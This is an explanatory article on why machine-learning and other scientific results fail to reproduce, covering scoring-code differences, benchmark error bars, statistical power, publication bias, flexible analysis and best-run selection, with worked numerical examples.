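# Why published machine-learning results fail to reproduce: small samples, publication bias, flexible analysis and the evidence from replication projects

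## What counts as reproducing a result

A published machine-learning result is reproducible if it comes out the same when someone else checks it. In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The results are mostly numbers, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the gap between a new method and an older one. When a second team tries to get the same numbers, some come out smaller, and some reported improvements disappear. Psychology, economics, neuroscience and cancer biology have the same problem.

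A published score can fail to reproduce simply because the scoring software differs, as happened in 2023 with Meta's LLaMA language models. Meta's paper reported their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, the largest LLaMA model got 48.8% on the same questions, far below the figure in the paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code. Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created the test, and with the Berkeley code the model got 63.6%. That code compares only the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D and picks the highest, even if some other word is more probable. The leaderboard's code compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and text. A rival model, Falcon-40B, scored higher than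 LLaMA with the leaderboard's code (52.7% to 48.8%) but lower with Berkeley's (55.8% to 63.6%). Volunteers later rewrote the leaderboard's code to match Berkeley's.

Checking a newer system's benchmark score also requires knowing which harness produced it, meaning the software that passes tasks to the model and collects its responses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with an adapter built for OpenAI's models, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

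### Four ways to check a result

A reproduction checks a result on the same data. The checker can run the original code or write new code from the paper's description. The second kind of reproduction is also a reimplementation. A robustness check keeps the data but uses a different, reasonable analysis. A replication tests the same claim on newly collected data. The definitions in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), written for the social and behavioral sciences, are similar. They have no separate category for reimplementation, which matters more in machine learning, where the method is itself software.

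Rerunning the original code is the easiest check, but it provides the least evidence that a result is correct. If the model was accidentally trained on the test questions, the code will repeat the error and produce the same inflated score. Even this check can fail because, as Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) note in *Position*, authors sometimes leave out of the public code a trick that raised the published score, such as combining the answers of several models, or report the best of several training runs.

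A reimplementation also tests whether the paper describes the method well enough for someone else to build it. When it fails, the fault may lie with the original result, the description or the new code, and the LLaMA case shows the risk of blaming the original too quickly. A failed replication is similarly ambiguous, because the new data may differ from the old in a way that affects the result.

Machine-learning authors do not keep to these words. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers from 2017 onwards that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted them into eight areas. The largest, at about 20% of the papers, was model selection: how to decide which of two models is better. About 17% dealt with whether another team can get the result from the authors'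 code and data, and 16% with whether another team can get it using different code or data. The rest dealt with:

- what motivates researchers to be rigorous (14%)
- whether the original authors can get their own result again (13%)
- how to keep a system working as its code and data age (13%)
- whether a method works on other data (4%)
- whether the people who label data do so consistently (4%)

Other fields use these terms no more consistently. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite one review that collected 34 definitions and another that found two schools using "reproducibility" and "replicability" with the meanings swapped. They also describe a team that defined reproducibility and then found a case its definition handled badly. The original study's code and data were incomplete or wrong, but the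 checkers wrote new code that gave the original results. Under the team's definition, this did not count as a reproduction.

The meaning of the term can also shift within a page. Hicsonmez and colleagues quote the definition of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, which requires the original authors' code and data. In the next paragraph they use the same term for a project designed to avoid looking at the authors' code.

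| Check | Data | Code or analysis | Name in Raff and colleagues | Name in Desai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction with the authors' code | Same | Same | Reproducibility | Dependent reproducibility |
| Reimplementation | Same | Same method, new code | Replicability | Independent reproducibility |
| Robustness check | Same | Different reasonable analysis | No separate name | Direct replicability |
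| Replication | New | Same method | Replicability | Direct replicability |

So a headline about the percentage of results that "reproduced" means little until one knows what the checkers ran, and on which data.

### Two kinds of paper

The kind of claim being tested also matters. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) distinguishes research on machine-learning methods from science that uses machine learning, where a model's performance is evidence for a claim about something else.

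A paper of the first sort proposes a method and compares it with others. The researchers train a model on one part of their data, the training set, and score it on a held-back part, the test set. The test score estimates how the model will do on cases it has never met, but the estimate is no longer fair if test data gets into training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their models. A baseline is the existing method that the new one has to beat. Every method has settings that a person must choose, such as the size of the model or how strongly it adjusts after each batch of examples. Tuning means trying many configurations and keeping the best, and the number tried is the tuning budget. Because the claim is a comparison, tuning the baseline too little can make a new method look as good as a real improvement would.

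Results also depend on chance. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, and a language model picks its words partly at random. The random seed is the number that fixes all these choices. Running the same program with the same seed should therefore give the same result, but Raff and colleagues note that differences in rounding between implementations and hardware can be enough to change it.

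The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score mostly reproduced, but its developers' explanation for the score did not. In June 2025, the Singapore lab Sapient reported that this very small model solved 41% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and credited a brain-inspired design with a slow planner and a fast worker. The test's organizers, ARC Prize, then ran the model on 100 hidden tasks, where it solved 32%. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* also reports what happened when they replaced the special design with an ordinary transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with the same number of parameters and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of the original model. A loop that feeds the model's answer back to it for another pass mattered much more, since going from one pass to two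 added 13 points.

The second sort of paper uses a model to learn about the world. Researchers might train one to predict which patients will develop a disease, or which countries will fall into civil war, and conclude from its accuracy that blood tests show early signs of the disease or that economic data can predict war. An inflated score then leads to a false claim about medicine or politics, and there may be no shared benchmark for checking the score, because each team has collected and split its own data.

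### How precise a score is

An effect size is the size of a difference or association. In a methods paper, it is usually the gap in points between the new method and the baseline. Psychologists often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, or Pearson's r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A small study can easily report a large effect even when it is very uncertain that the effect exists.

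The standard error deals with the second matter. It measures how far a score would typically stray if one repeated the measurement with a fresh sample. For tasks that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share solved and n the number of tasks. Take a model that solves 79% of 500 tasks. Five hundred is a realistic number: it is the size of the Verified version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. Here p(1 − p) is 0.166. Divide by 500, take the square root, and the standard error is 0.018, or 1.8 points. The usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 75.4% to 82.6%. A rival that solves 78% is one point behind, which comes to five tasks, and may be no worse at all.

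Miller treats the 500 tasks as a sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks, because people want to know about the skill. A score of 395 out of 500 therefore has error even though the count is exact, since another 500 tasks from the pool would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, allows for exceptions where the list itself is what matters, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public or a set of famous unsolved problems.

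Wang splits the total noise into data noise, which comes from which questions happened to be drawn, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different tries. A common way to get error bars is to run the same benchmark five times and look at the spread, but this measures only prediction noise. Reproducing a result on the same data also misses data noise, which only shows up with new questions.

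The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several questions about it. When Miller allowed for this with real scores, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

When two models are tested on the same tasks, their scores are correlated, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The standard error of the gap between them should therefore come from a paired calculation, which uses the difference on each task. Suppose both models solve 350 tasks, neither solves 65, only the first solves 45 and only the rival solves 40, so that they score 79% and 78%. The gap comes entirely from the 85 tasks on which they differ, and its standard error is 1.8 points, the same as for a single score. If the models had been tested on different tasks, the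 squares of their standard errors would add, and the standard error of the gap would be 2.6 points.

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the paired error of a difference is usually close to the error of one model's score, so a reader who has only the overall percentages can make a fair guess at it. The paired error can be smaller when the models are very similar. If the two models disagreed on just 15 tasks, with one solving ten of them and the other five, the error would fall to 0.8 points, but a one-point lead would still be unconvincing.

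The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. For a one-point gap with a standard error of 1.8 points, it is about 0.59. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. A p-value of 0.59 does not show that the models are equally good, and a p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 96% chance that the difference is real.

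The same test applies to the drop in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score from 41% to 32%. The first score comes from 400 tasks and the second from 100 different ones, so the results can't be paired by task. The standard error of the 9-point gap is about 5.3 points and the p-value is about 0.09, so chance could have produced the drop. The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty, because ARC Prize had never matched them.

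Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 500 tasks and one answer to each, a model that is one point better than its rival would show a significant difference, in either direction, only about 8% of the time. Raising that to 80%, the usual target, would take about 13,000 tasks. Larger gaps take fewer tasks to detect. In Miller's worked example, which has slightly less noise, a three-point gap requires 969 questions. Asking each question many times and averaging the answers also helps by reducing the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points for an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem, and at 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

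Low power also makes it hard to interpret a comparison that finds no discrepancy. Epoch AI, a research group, compared published scores for eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs. No gap was larger than 2.8 points, the lowest p-value was 0.32, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points. With an error of 2.8, the test would miss a three-point overstatement about four times in five, and six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's. The comparison is good evidence against gaps of 15 points, like LLaMA's, but weak evidence against gaps of two or three.

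## Theory: how small samples and selective publication produce false and inflated findings

Low power hides real effects. Even when nobody cheats, it also makes significant results less trustworthy, because more of them are false and the real effects among them look larger than they are.

### Why a significant result can be false

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and count a result as a finding when its p-value is below 0.05. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the 100 true effects. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 5% pass the threshold by chance, giving 45 false positives. So 80 of the 125 findings are true, or 64%. If the studies are smaller and have only 20% power, the researchers detect 20 true effects but still get 45 false positives, and only 31% of their findings are true. The share of findings that are false can be well above 5% because the threshold limits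 only the share of false hypotheses that pass.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, put this calculation in general form. Let R be the odds that a tested hypothesis is true, here 100 to 900, or 1/9, and let α be the threshold. For every false hypothesis there are R true ones. The tests detect power × R of the true ones, and α of the false ones get through. The share of findings that are true, which Ioannidis calls the positive predictive value (PPV), is therefore

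PPV = power × R / (power × R + α)

*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) points out that the calculation is simpler in odds, because the odds that a finding is true after a significant result are the odds before it multiplied by power/α. With α = 0.05, a significant result multiplies the odds by 16 at 80% power and by 4 at 20% power. If the starting odds are 1 to 9, a significant finding is more likely true than false only when power is above 45%.

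The starting odds can be far worse than that. Ioannidis imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant whose p-value is just below 0.05 has about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten.

He then adds a bias term, u, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for example because they dropped some patients or switched to a different outcome. If u is 10% in the example with 80% power, 2 of the 20 true effects that the tests missed become findings, as do about 86 of the 855 false hypotheses that the tests had correctly rejected. The share of findings that are true falls from 64% to 39%.

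| Power | Bias (u) | True positives | False positives | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% | none | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 80% | 10% | 82 | 131 | 39% |
| 20% | 10% | 28 | 131 | 18% |
| 80% | 30% | 86 | 302 | 22% |
| 20% | 30% | 44 | 302 | 13% |

In this example, a bias of 10% does slightly less damage than a drop in power from 80% to 20%. A bias of 30% does more damage than that drop, because it turns many of the 900 false hypotheses into findings.

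Ioannidis chose values of power, prior odds (R) and bias (u) for several kinds of medical research. For a large, well-run randomized trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, he assumed 10% bias and calculated that 85% of positive findings would be true. For an exploratory study of disease risks with good power, 30% bias and 1-to-10 odds that a tested link is real, the figure was 20%. He thought most research was closer to the second case, and concluded that most findings are false for most designs and fields.

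### Why significant effects are too large

Even a true finding can be badly wrong about the size of the effect. Suppose a psychologist compares two groups of 20 people, and the true difference between them is 0.2 standard deviations. The standard error of the measured difference is √(2/20), or 0.32 standard deviations. To be significant, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.62 standard deviations. Any significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least three times the true difference.

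This study has about 10% power. Its significant estimates would average 0.76, nearly four times the true effect, and about one in twenty of them would have the wrong sign. With 390 people per group, power would be 80% and any estimate above 0.14 would be significant, so an accurate estimate would usually be significant.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call an exaggerated effect size a Type M (magnitude) error and an estimate with the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error. If estimates follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, significant results overstate the true effect by only 12% on average at 80% power. The overstatement becomes serious below 50% power, and wrong signs become common below 10%.

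Gelman and Carlin give the example of a 2007 paper by Kanazawa, which reported that 56% of the first-born children of very attractive parents were girls, against 48% for other parents (2,972 people, p = 0.015). But factors such as the parents' age or race shift the sex ratio by about two percentage points at most, and Gelman and Carlin expected any effect of looks to be well under one point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from a study of this size would overstate it by a factor of 25 on average and would have a 40% chance of being in the wrong direction.

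Calculating the study's power from its own estimate of 8 points would have revealed no problem, because power is almost 70% if the true effect is that large. Gelman and Carlin therefore want researchers to take the plausible effect size from outside the study. This is the method's strength but also its weak point, because there may be little outside evidence about a new effect.

Power this low is common in some fields. In 2013 Button and colleagues estimated the power of 730 neuroscience studies. They took the combined result of each of 49 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) as the true effect and calculated each study's chance of detecting it. The median was 21%. For brain imaging it was 8%, according to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*.

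Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalyzed the same 730 studies and found that the median combined groups with very different power. Power was especially low in studies linking single candidate genes to traits. It was extremely low where the meta-analysis had found no effect, which is nearly automatic because a study can't have much power to detect an effect of about zero. The 21% median therefore doesn't describe neuroscience as a whole, and some parts have less power. However, if the published studies overestimate effects, so do the meta-analyses, and true power is lower than estimated.

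### The file drawer

Averaging many small studies would cancel out their errors if all of them were available. Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, described the worst case, in which journals contain the 5% of studies that were significant by chance and the other 95% remain unpublished in file drawers.

Suppose many teams run the study with 20 people per group, and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction. If the true effect is 0.2, the published estimates will average about 0.77, whether there are ten of them or a hundred. Adding studies narrows the error bars but leaves the average too high.

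If the true effect is zero, the published estimates average 0.74. Someone who reads only the published studies can hardly tell a small effect from none, because the publication threshold determines almost all of the published average. Ioannidis makes the same point about what he calls a null field, where there is nothing to discover. If 60 nutrients all appear to raise the risk of some tumor by 20% to 40%, but none of them really does, the published figures measure only the field's bias.

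Rosenthal's remedy was to calculate how many unpublished null studies it would take to make the combined result non-significant. If the number is implausibly large, the finding is probably safe. The standard version adds up the published studies' z-scores (each study's estimate divided by its standard error), squares the sum, divides by 2.7 and subtracts the number of published studies.

Ten published studies of a nonexistent effect, filtered as above, would have z-scores averaging 2.34. Rosenthal's calculation then gives 192 as the number of missing studies needed to make the combined result nonsignificant. But it assumes that the missing studies average exactly zero. If journals have removed the highest scores, the rest average slightly less than zero, and about 100 are enough. In this example about 390 studies would be unpublished, since only one in 40 gets published. Even a number as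 large as 192 is therefore a poor guarantee that an effect is real.

### Regression to the mean

An estimate is the true effect plus random error. When editors or readers select results because they are large, those results tend to be overestimates. A repeat of the same study has a new random error, so on average its result is closer to the truth. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The selection causes the inflation, so if a journal accepted studies before anyone knew the results, their estimates would on average be neither too high nor too low.

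We should therefore expect a replication of a published finding to show a smaller effect, even if the finding is true and the original team did everything right. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports 26 replications whose effects averaged 45% of the original size. The average was about 70% among the 14 replications that were themselves significant. By contrast, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found that replication effects were, on average, about as large as the originals. The theory allows for this, because studies with high power exaggerate effects only slightly.

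Regression to the mean can also cause a replication to fail. If a second team reads that the effect is 0.62 and plans for 80% power, it will recruit about 41 people per group. If the true effect is 0.2, the replication has only 15% power and will probably miss it. *Finding the right power balance* cites an analysis of 23,551 randomized clinical trials with a median power of about 13%, and suggests that the researchers made the same mistake by planning them around inflated effects from earlier papers.

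Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, accepted Ioannidis's argument but showed that a successful replication makes a finding much more likely to be true. In the example with 20% power, suppose the 20 true and 45 false findings are tested again in equally weak studies. About 4 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones will be significant again, which raises the share of true findings from 31% to 64%.

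### How much of the argument survives its critics

The best-known objection to Ioannidis is that he assumed most of what he set out to prove. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, pointed out that the only kinds of study whose findings he rated more likely true than false were those he had assumed from the start had at least an even chance of being true. They attributed this to two features of his model.

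One objection is that every significant result gets the same weight. At 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 16, whether the p-value is 0.04 or 0.0001. If the exact p-value is used instead, a result of 0.001 multiplies the odds by 99, which raises a hypothesis's chance of being true from 1% to 50%. But a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds by only 2.7, so the factor of 16 is too high for the many published results that are only just significant.

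The other is the bias term. Even the 10% bias that Ioannidis treats as minimal cuts the factor from 16 to 5.7, and 30% cuts it to 2.6. He applies the same term to very different behavior. Goodman and Greenland describe a drug trial that finds no effect on deaths but a clear improvement in heart function. Authors who emphasize the improvement mislead nobody about it, while those who manipulate the data to show fewer deaths do mislead readers but are probably much rarer.

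In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply*, Ioannidis (2007) answered that his formula works with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He also thought that most findings outside large randomized trials would be false even without bias. He showed that, with bias, a finding can't be more likely true than false unless the bias term u is smaller than R, however large the study is. The algebra is correct but doesn't establish the actual value of u, and Goodman and Greenland's objection to the bias term is their strongest.

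They also disagreed about popular fields. Ioannidis had argued that findings are less reliable when more teams chase them. Goodman and Greenland replied that one team's significant result is just as likely to be true however many other teams there are. If ten teams each test all 1,000 hypotheses with 20% power, 31% of all their significant results are true, as before. But if each hypothesis gets one paper as soon as any team finds a significant result, the journals will contain 89 true findings and 361 false ones, or 20% true. So Ioannidis is right about fields where null results stay unpublished, but Goodman and Greenland are right about fields where all results are published. In a 2014 interview (*PLOS interview with John Ioannidis*), Ioannidis similarly said that his claim holds when scientists compete in silos without sharing results.

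Jager and Leek (2013), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to measure the share of significant findings that are false instead of assuming it. They collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals. When there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the p-values of false findings should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The p-values of real effects cluster near zero. From the shape of the whole distribution, they estimated that 14% of the significant results were false.

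Selective reporting biases Jager and Leek's method. If researchers run 20 tests and report only the smallest p-value, the p-values of false findings cluster near zero, as those of real findings do. Jager and Leek simulated this and found that their estimates of the false discovery rate were too low, though less so when the true rate was small, as they believed it was in medicine. But they knew only that their estimate was small, and a method that underestimates the rate can give a small estimate even when the true rate is larger.

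Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, dealt with several objections to that paper. They used only clinical trials, took one p-value from each abstract, and estimated the highest false share that the data allow. This depends only on the threshold and on D, the share of all tests, published or not, that are significant:

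maximum false share = (1 − D)/D × α/(1 − α)

If 30 of every 100 tests are significant, at most 12% of the significant results are false. Since journals do not publish the nonsignificant tests, Schimmack and Bartoš estimated D, the share of all tests that are significant, from the distribution of the significant results. Their estimate was about 29%, which puts the maximum false share at 13%, with a range of 8% to 21%. They also found clear publication bias, so the effects in these trials are probably too large even though most of them are real.

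These estimates contradict Ioannidis's title but are consistent with his table, in which he put good randomized trials at 85% true, or 15% false. Schimmack and Bartoš studied trials in leading journals, and false findings may be more common in other research. *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area* covered 94 journals and estimated higher false rates in cancer journals and in less-cited ones. Nobody has good estimates of R and u for research in general, so the claim that most findings are false remains unproven for science as a whole, and it is probably wrong for large trials in top medical journals.

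Gelman (2017), in *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false*, argues that an effect of exactly zero is almost never plausible in social science, so calling a finding "true" because the effect is not zero is not very informative. His objection is weaker for tightly controlled experiments, and he allows that telepathy, for one, really could have zero effect. The argument that published effects are exaggerated holds even if no effect is exactly zero. It is the strongest part of the theory because it requires only noisy estimates and a preference for large ones, and both sides of the dispute accept that publication has that preference.

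### What carries over to benchmark papers

A typical benchmark paper reports that a new method scored higher than a baseline, often without any significance test. Ioannidis's percentages do not apply to such a paper because there is no significance threshold to put into his formula, but his reasoning still does. Without a threshold, false findings are more likely, because a method that is no better than the baseline will score higher about half the time, whereas it would pass a significance test at the 5% level about one time in 20.

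Suppose researchers test 1,000 new ideas, of which 100 improve accuracy by one point and the others change nothing. They test each idea on 500 tasks, where the measured gap between two models has a standard error of about 1.8 points. About 71 of the ideas that work and 450 of those that don't will score higher than the baseline, so only about one in seven apparent improvements is real. That share would be higher if many of the bad ideas substantially reduced accuracy, because those would rarely beat the baseline.

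Exaggeration, however, is milder when authors report any gain, significant or not. Among methods that are truly one point better and also score higher in the comparison, the average reported gain is 1.9 points. If authors reported only significant gains, the smallest would be 3.5 points.

Leaderboards add a different kind of selection. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, a genetics paper, distinguishes the bias caused by selecting results that pass a threshold from the bias caused by ranking many candidates and looking at the top. Ranking requires no significance test. If twenty equally good models take the same 500 tasks and their scores differ only by the noise described above, the top scorer will lead the average by about 2.4 points, and that lead will on average disappear on new tasks.

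The file drawer problem also occurs in machine learning. A researcher who tries several versions of a method and publishes only the one that beat the baseline leaves the failures out of the record. In 2005, Ioannidis gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field whose methods were still experimental and where researchers reported only the "best" results.

How much this matters depends on the size of the gain compared with the noise. A 20-point improvement on 500 tasks is about eleven standard errors, too large to get by luck from picking the best of a few hundred attempts. It could still come from leaked test data or a weak baseline, which are not sampling errors, so adding tasks does not reduce them. Ioannidis's formula applies directly to papers that use machine learning to test a claim about medicine or politics, because their hypotheses can be true or false.

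## Theory: how flexible analysis finds patterns in noise

Ioannidis's bias term u covers everything that turns a negative analysis into a positive finding. Much of this bias comes from flexible analysis, the freedom to choose data, measures, settings and tests after seeing results. A study of pure noise should give a significant result 5% of the time, but enough flexibility raises that to more than half the time, even if the researchers do nothing they would consider dishonest.

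### Many tests, forking paths and late hypotheses

The simplest kind of flexibility is to run many tests and report only the best one. If a researcher runs k independent tests on noise, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If there is no real effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive across independent tests is about 10% for two tests, 40% for ten and just over 50% for 14. Tests on the same people are usually correlated, which makes the chance smaller, but it is still well above 5%.

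Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a form of flexible analysis that is harder to notice. The researcher runs a single test, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. In their example, a researcher believes that Democrats do better on a short mathematics test when the questions are about health care, and that Republicans do better when they are about the military. The data show this pattern among men but not women. This fits the theory if men are more ideological, so the researcher tests the men and reports p = 0.03. But a pattern only among women would also have fitted, if women are more sensitive to context, as would a pattern across everyone or a difference between the sexes.

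If there are equal numbers of men and women and no real effect, the chance that at least one of those four comparisons is significant is about 13%. A researcher who always tests whichever comparison stands out will therefore report a false effect about 13% of the time, while truthfully saying that each study involved only one test. The p-value describes what would happen over many repetitions of a study, so the tests that the researcher would have run on other data also count. The researcher can also choose how to sort people into parties on a seven-point scale and what to do with independents, and each of these choices raises the rate.

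Gelman and Loken found such choices in two papers published in the same psychology journal in 2013. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink, comparing days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied fertility and voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. They also reported opposite effects for single and married women, whereas Beall and Tracy reported one effect for all women. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believed them, but pointed out that the hypothesis did not specify which colors and days to count.

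This criticism is hard to prove in any single case because nobody can observe what a team would have done with different data. The fact that two teams chose different days doesn't show that either would have chosen differently with other data. Gelman and Loken answer that researchers who fixed every detail in advance could have preregistered the analysis by publishing a dated plan before seeing the data. The lack of such a plan is a fair reason to discount a p-value, but it isn't evidence that the effect is false. They also limit the criticism to noisy studies of small effects. If an effect is large and the measurements are precise, nearly every choice of analysis will find it.

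A researcher can also change the hypothesis instead of the test. Kerr (1998) coined the term *HARKing*, "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come before them. This misleads readers about how plausible the hypothesis was before the study. With 80% power and no other bias, a significant result is 94% likely to be correct if the hypothesis had an even chance of being true, but only 64% likely if its odds were 1 to 9.

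Researchers disagree about how much damage HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) does. Rubin argues in *The Costs of HARKing* that its costs are misconceived, come from other practices or lack evidence, and that it is too early to blame HARKing for low replication rates. He is partly right, because rewriting an introduction does not change the data. Someone who ran one planned test at the 5% significance level and only later thought of an explanation still had a 5% chance of a false positive if there was no real effect. HARKing does more harm when the new explanation hides how many other relationships the researcher looked at.

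### Four small freedoms

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much ordinary research choices can together raise the false-positive rate. For each of several situations, they simulated 15,000 experiments using random numbers with no real effect. The basic experiment compared two groups of 20 people. The simulated researcher could make up to four kinds of choice, and the team counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p < 0.05.

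| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two outcomes and test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the result is not significant at 20 | 7.7% |
| Test with or without gender as a control, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Both outcomes and extra people | 14.4% |
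| Outcomes, extra people and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Combining all the options gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 possible analyses of one experiment. Because these analyses reuse the same data, together they produce a false positive only about as often as 18 independent tests would. A stricter threshold of p < 0.01 helps, but a researcher with all four freedoms still gets a false positive 21.5% of the time.

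Checking the data repeatedly can raise the false-positive rate above what the table shows. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each new person to both groups, and stops when the result is significant or each group reaches 50 gets a false positive 22% of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data based on interim results.

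The team also ran a real experiment to show that these freedoms can support an impossible claim. In the version written like a normal paper, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger by birth date (p = 0.040). That version left out a third song and 14 of the 34 students. The researchers had also checked the results after about every ten students and collected many other measures, from political orientation to the square root of 100. The effect was significant only after they controlled for the age of each student's father. Without that control, p was 0.33.

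The 61% is the error rate for a researcher who studies a nonexistent effect and uses all four freedoms. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critical account, says the article suggested that most published results in psychology could be false positives. The simulation can't establish that, because the share of published findings that are false also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If flexible researchers find every real effect, about 62% of their findings are true when half of the tested hypotheses are true, and about 15% when one in ten is. The simulation also doesn't measure how many researchers use all four freedoms in one study.

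### Picking the best run

Machine-learning researchers make the same kinds of choices when they decide which benchmarks to report, which metric to use, which random seeds to run, when to stop training and how to word the prompt. Leaving out a benchmark on which the method lost is like dropping a condition from a psychology experiment. Someone who tries every combination of three seeds, three stopping points and four prompts has 36 scores for one method on one benchmark. These scores usually don't have to pass a significance test before publication, so picking the best one mainly inflates the reported score.

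Suppose the scores of k equally good runs follow a bell curve, with standard deviation 1 and average 0. The expected value of the best one is

E = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single run scores below x. The expression follows from the fact that the best run scores x when one of the k runs lands there and the other k − 1 land below. For k = 10 it comes to 1.54.

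| Runs tried | How far the best exceeds the average, in standard deviations | Chance of beating an equally good baseline run once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 98% |

An unequal tuning budget alone can therefore make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose that both methods' scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, and that a team tries 50 configurations of its own method and five of the baseline. On average, its best score will be 2.25 points above the mean and the baseline's best 1.16 points above, so the new method will appear to lead by about 1.1 points. Each of the 55 runs is equally likely to produce the highest score, so the new method will win 50 times out of 55, or 91% of the time. With ten runs each, both best scores would be too high by 1.54 points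 on average, but the comparison would be fair.

This example assumes that configurations differ only by luck, so the winner's lead vanishes when someone reruns it with a new seed. Often some configurations really are better, and the lead survives a rerun. It is still weak evidence that the method is better, because the baseline might have gained as much from 50 tries. Rerunning the original code can't detect this problem.

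In practice, picking the highest score often overstates accuracy by less than the formula suggests. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared eight prompt and sampling settings of one small language model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They repeatedly drew 64 questions, scored every setting on them and picked the highest score. On average, it overstated the accuracy of the best setting by 3.1 points. Each score had a standard error of about 6 points, so eight equally good settings with independent errors would have given an overstatement of about 8.5 points. The actual figure was lower because the settings were not equally good and hard questions lowered all the scores together. When the team instead scored each setting on its own eight questions, still 64 in total, the overstatement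 was 18.9 points.

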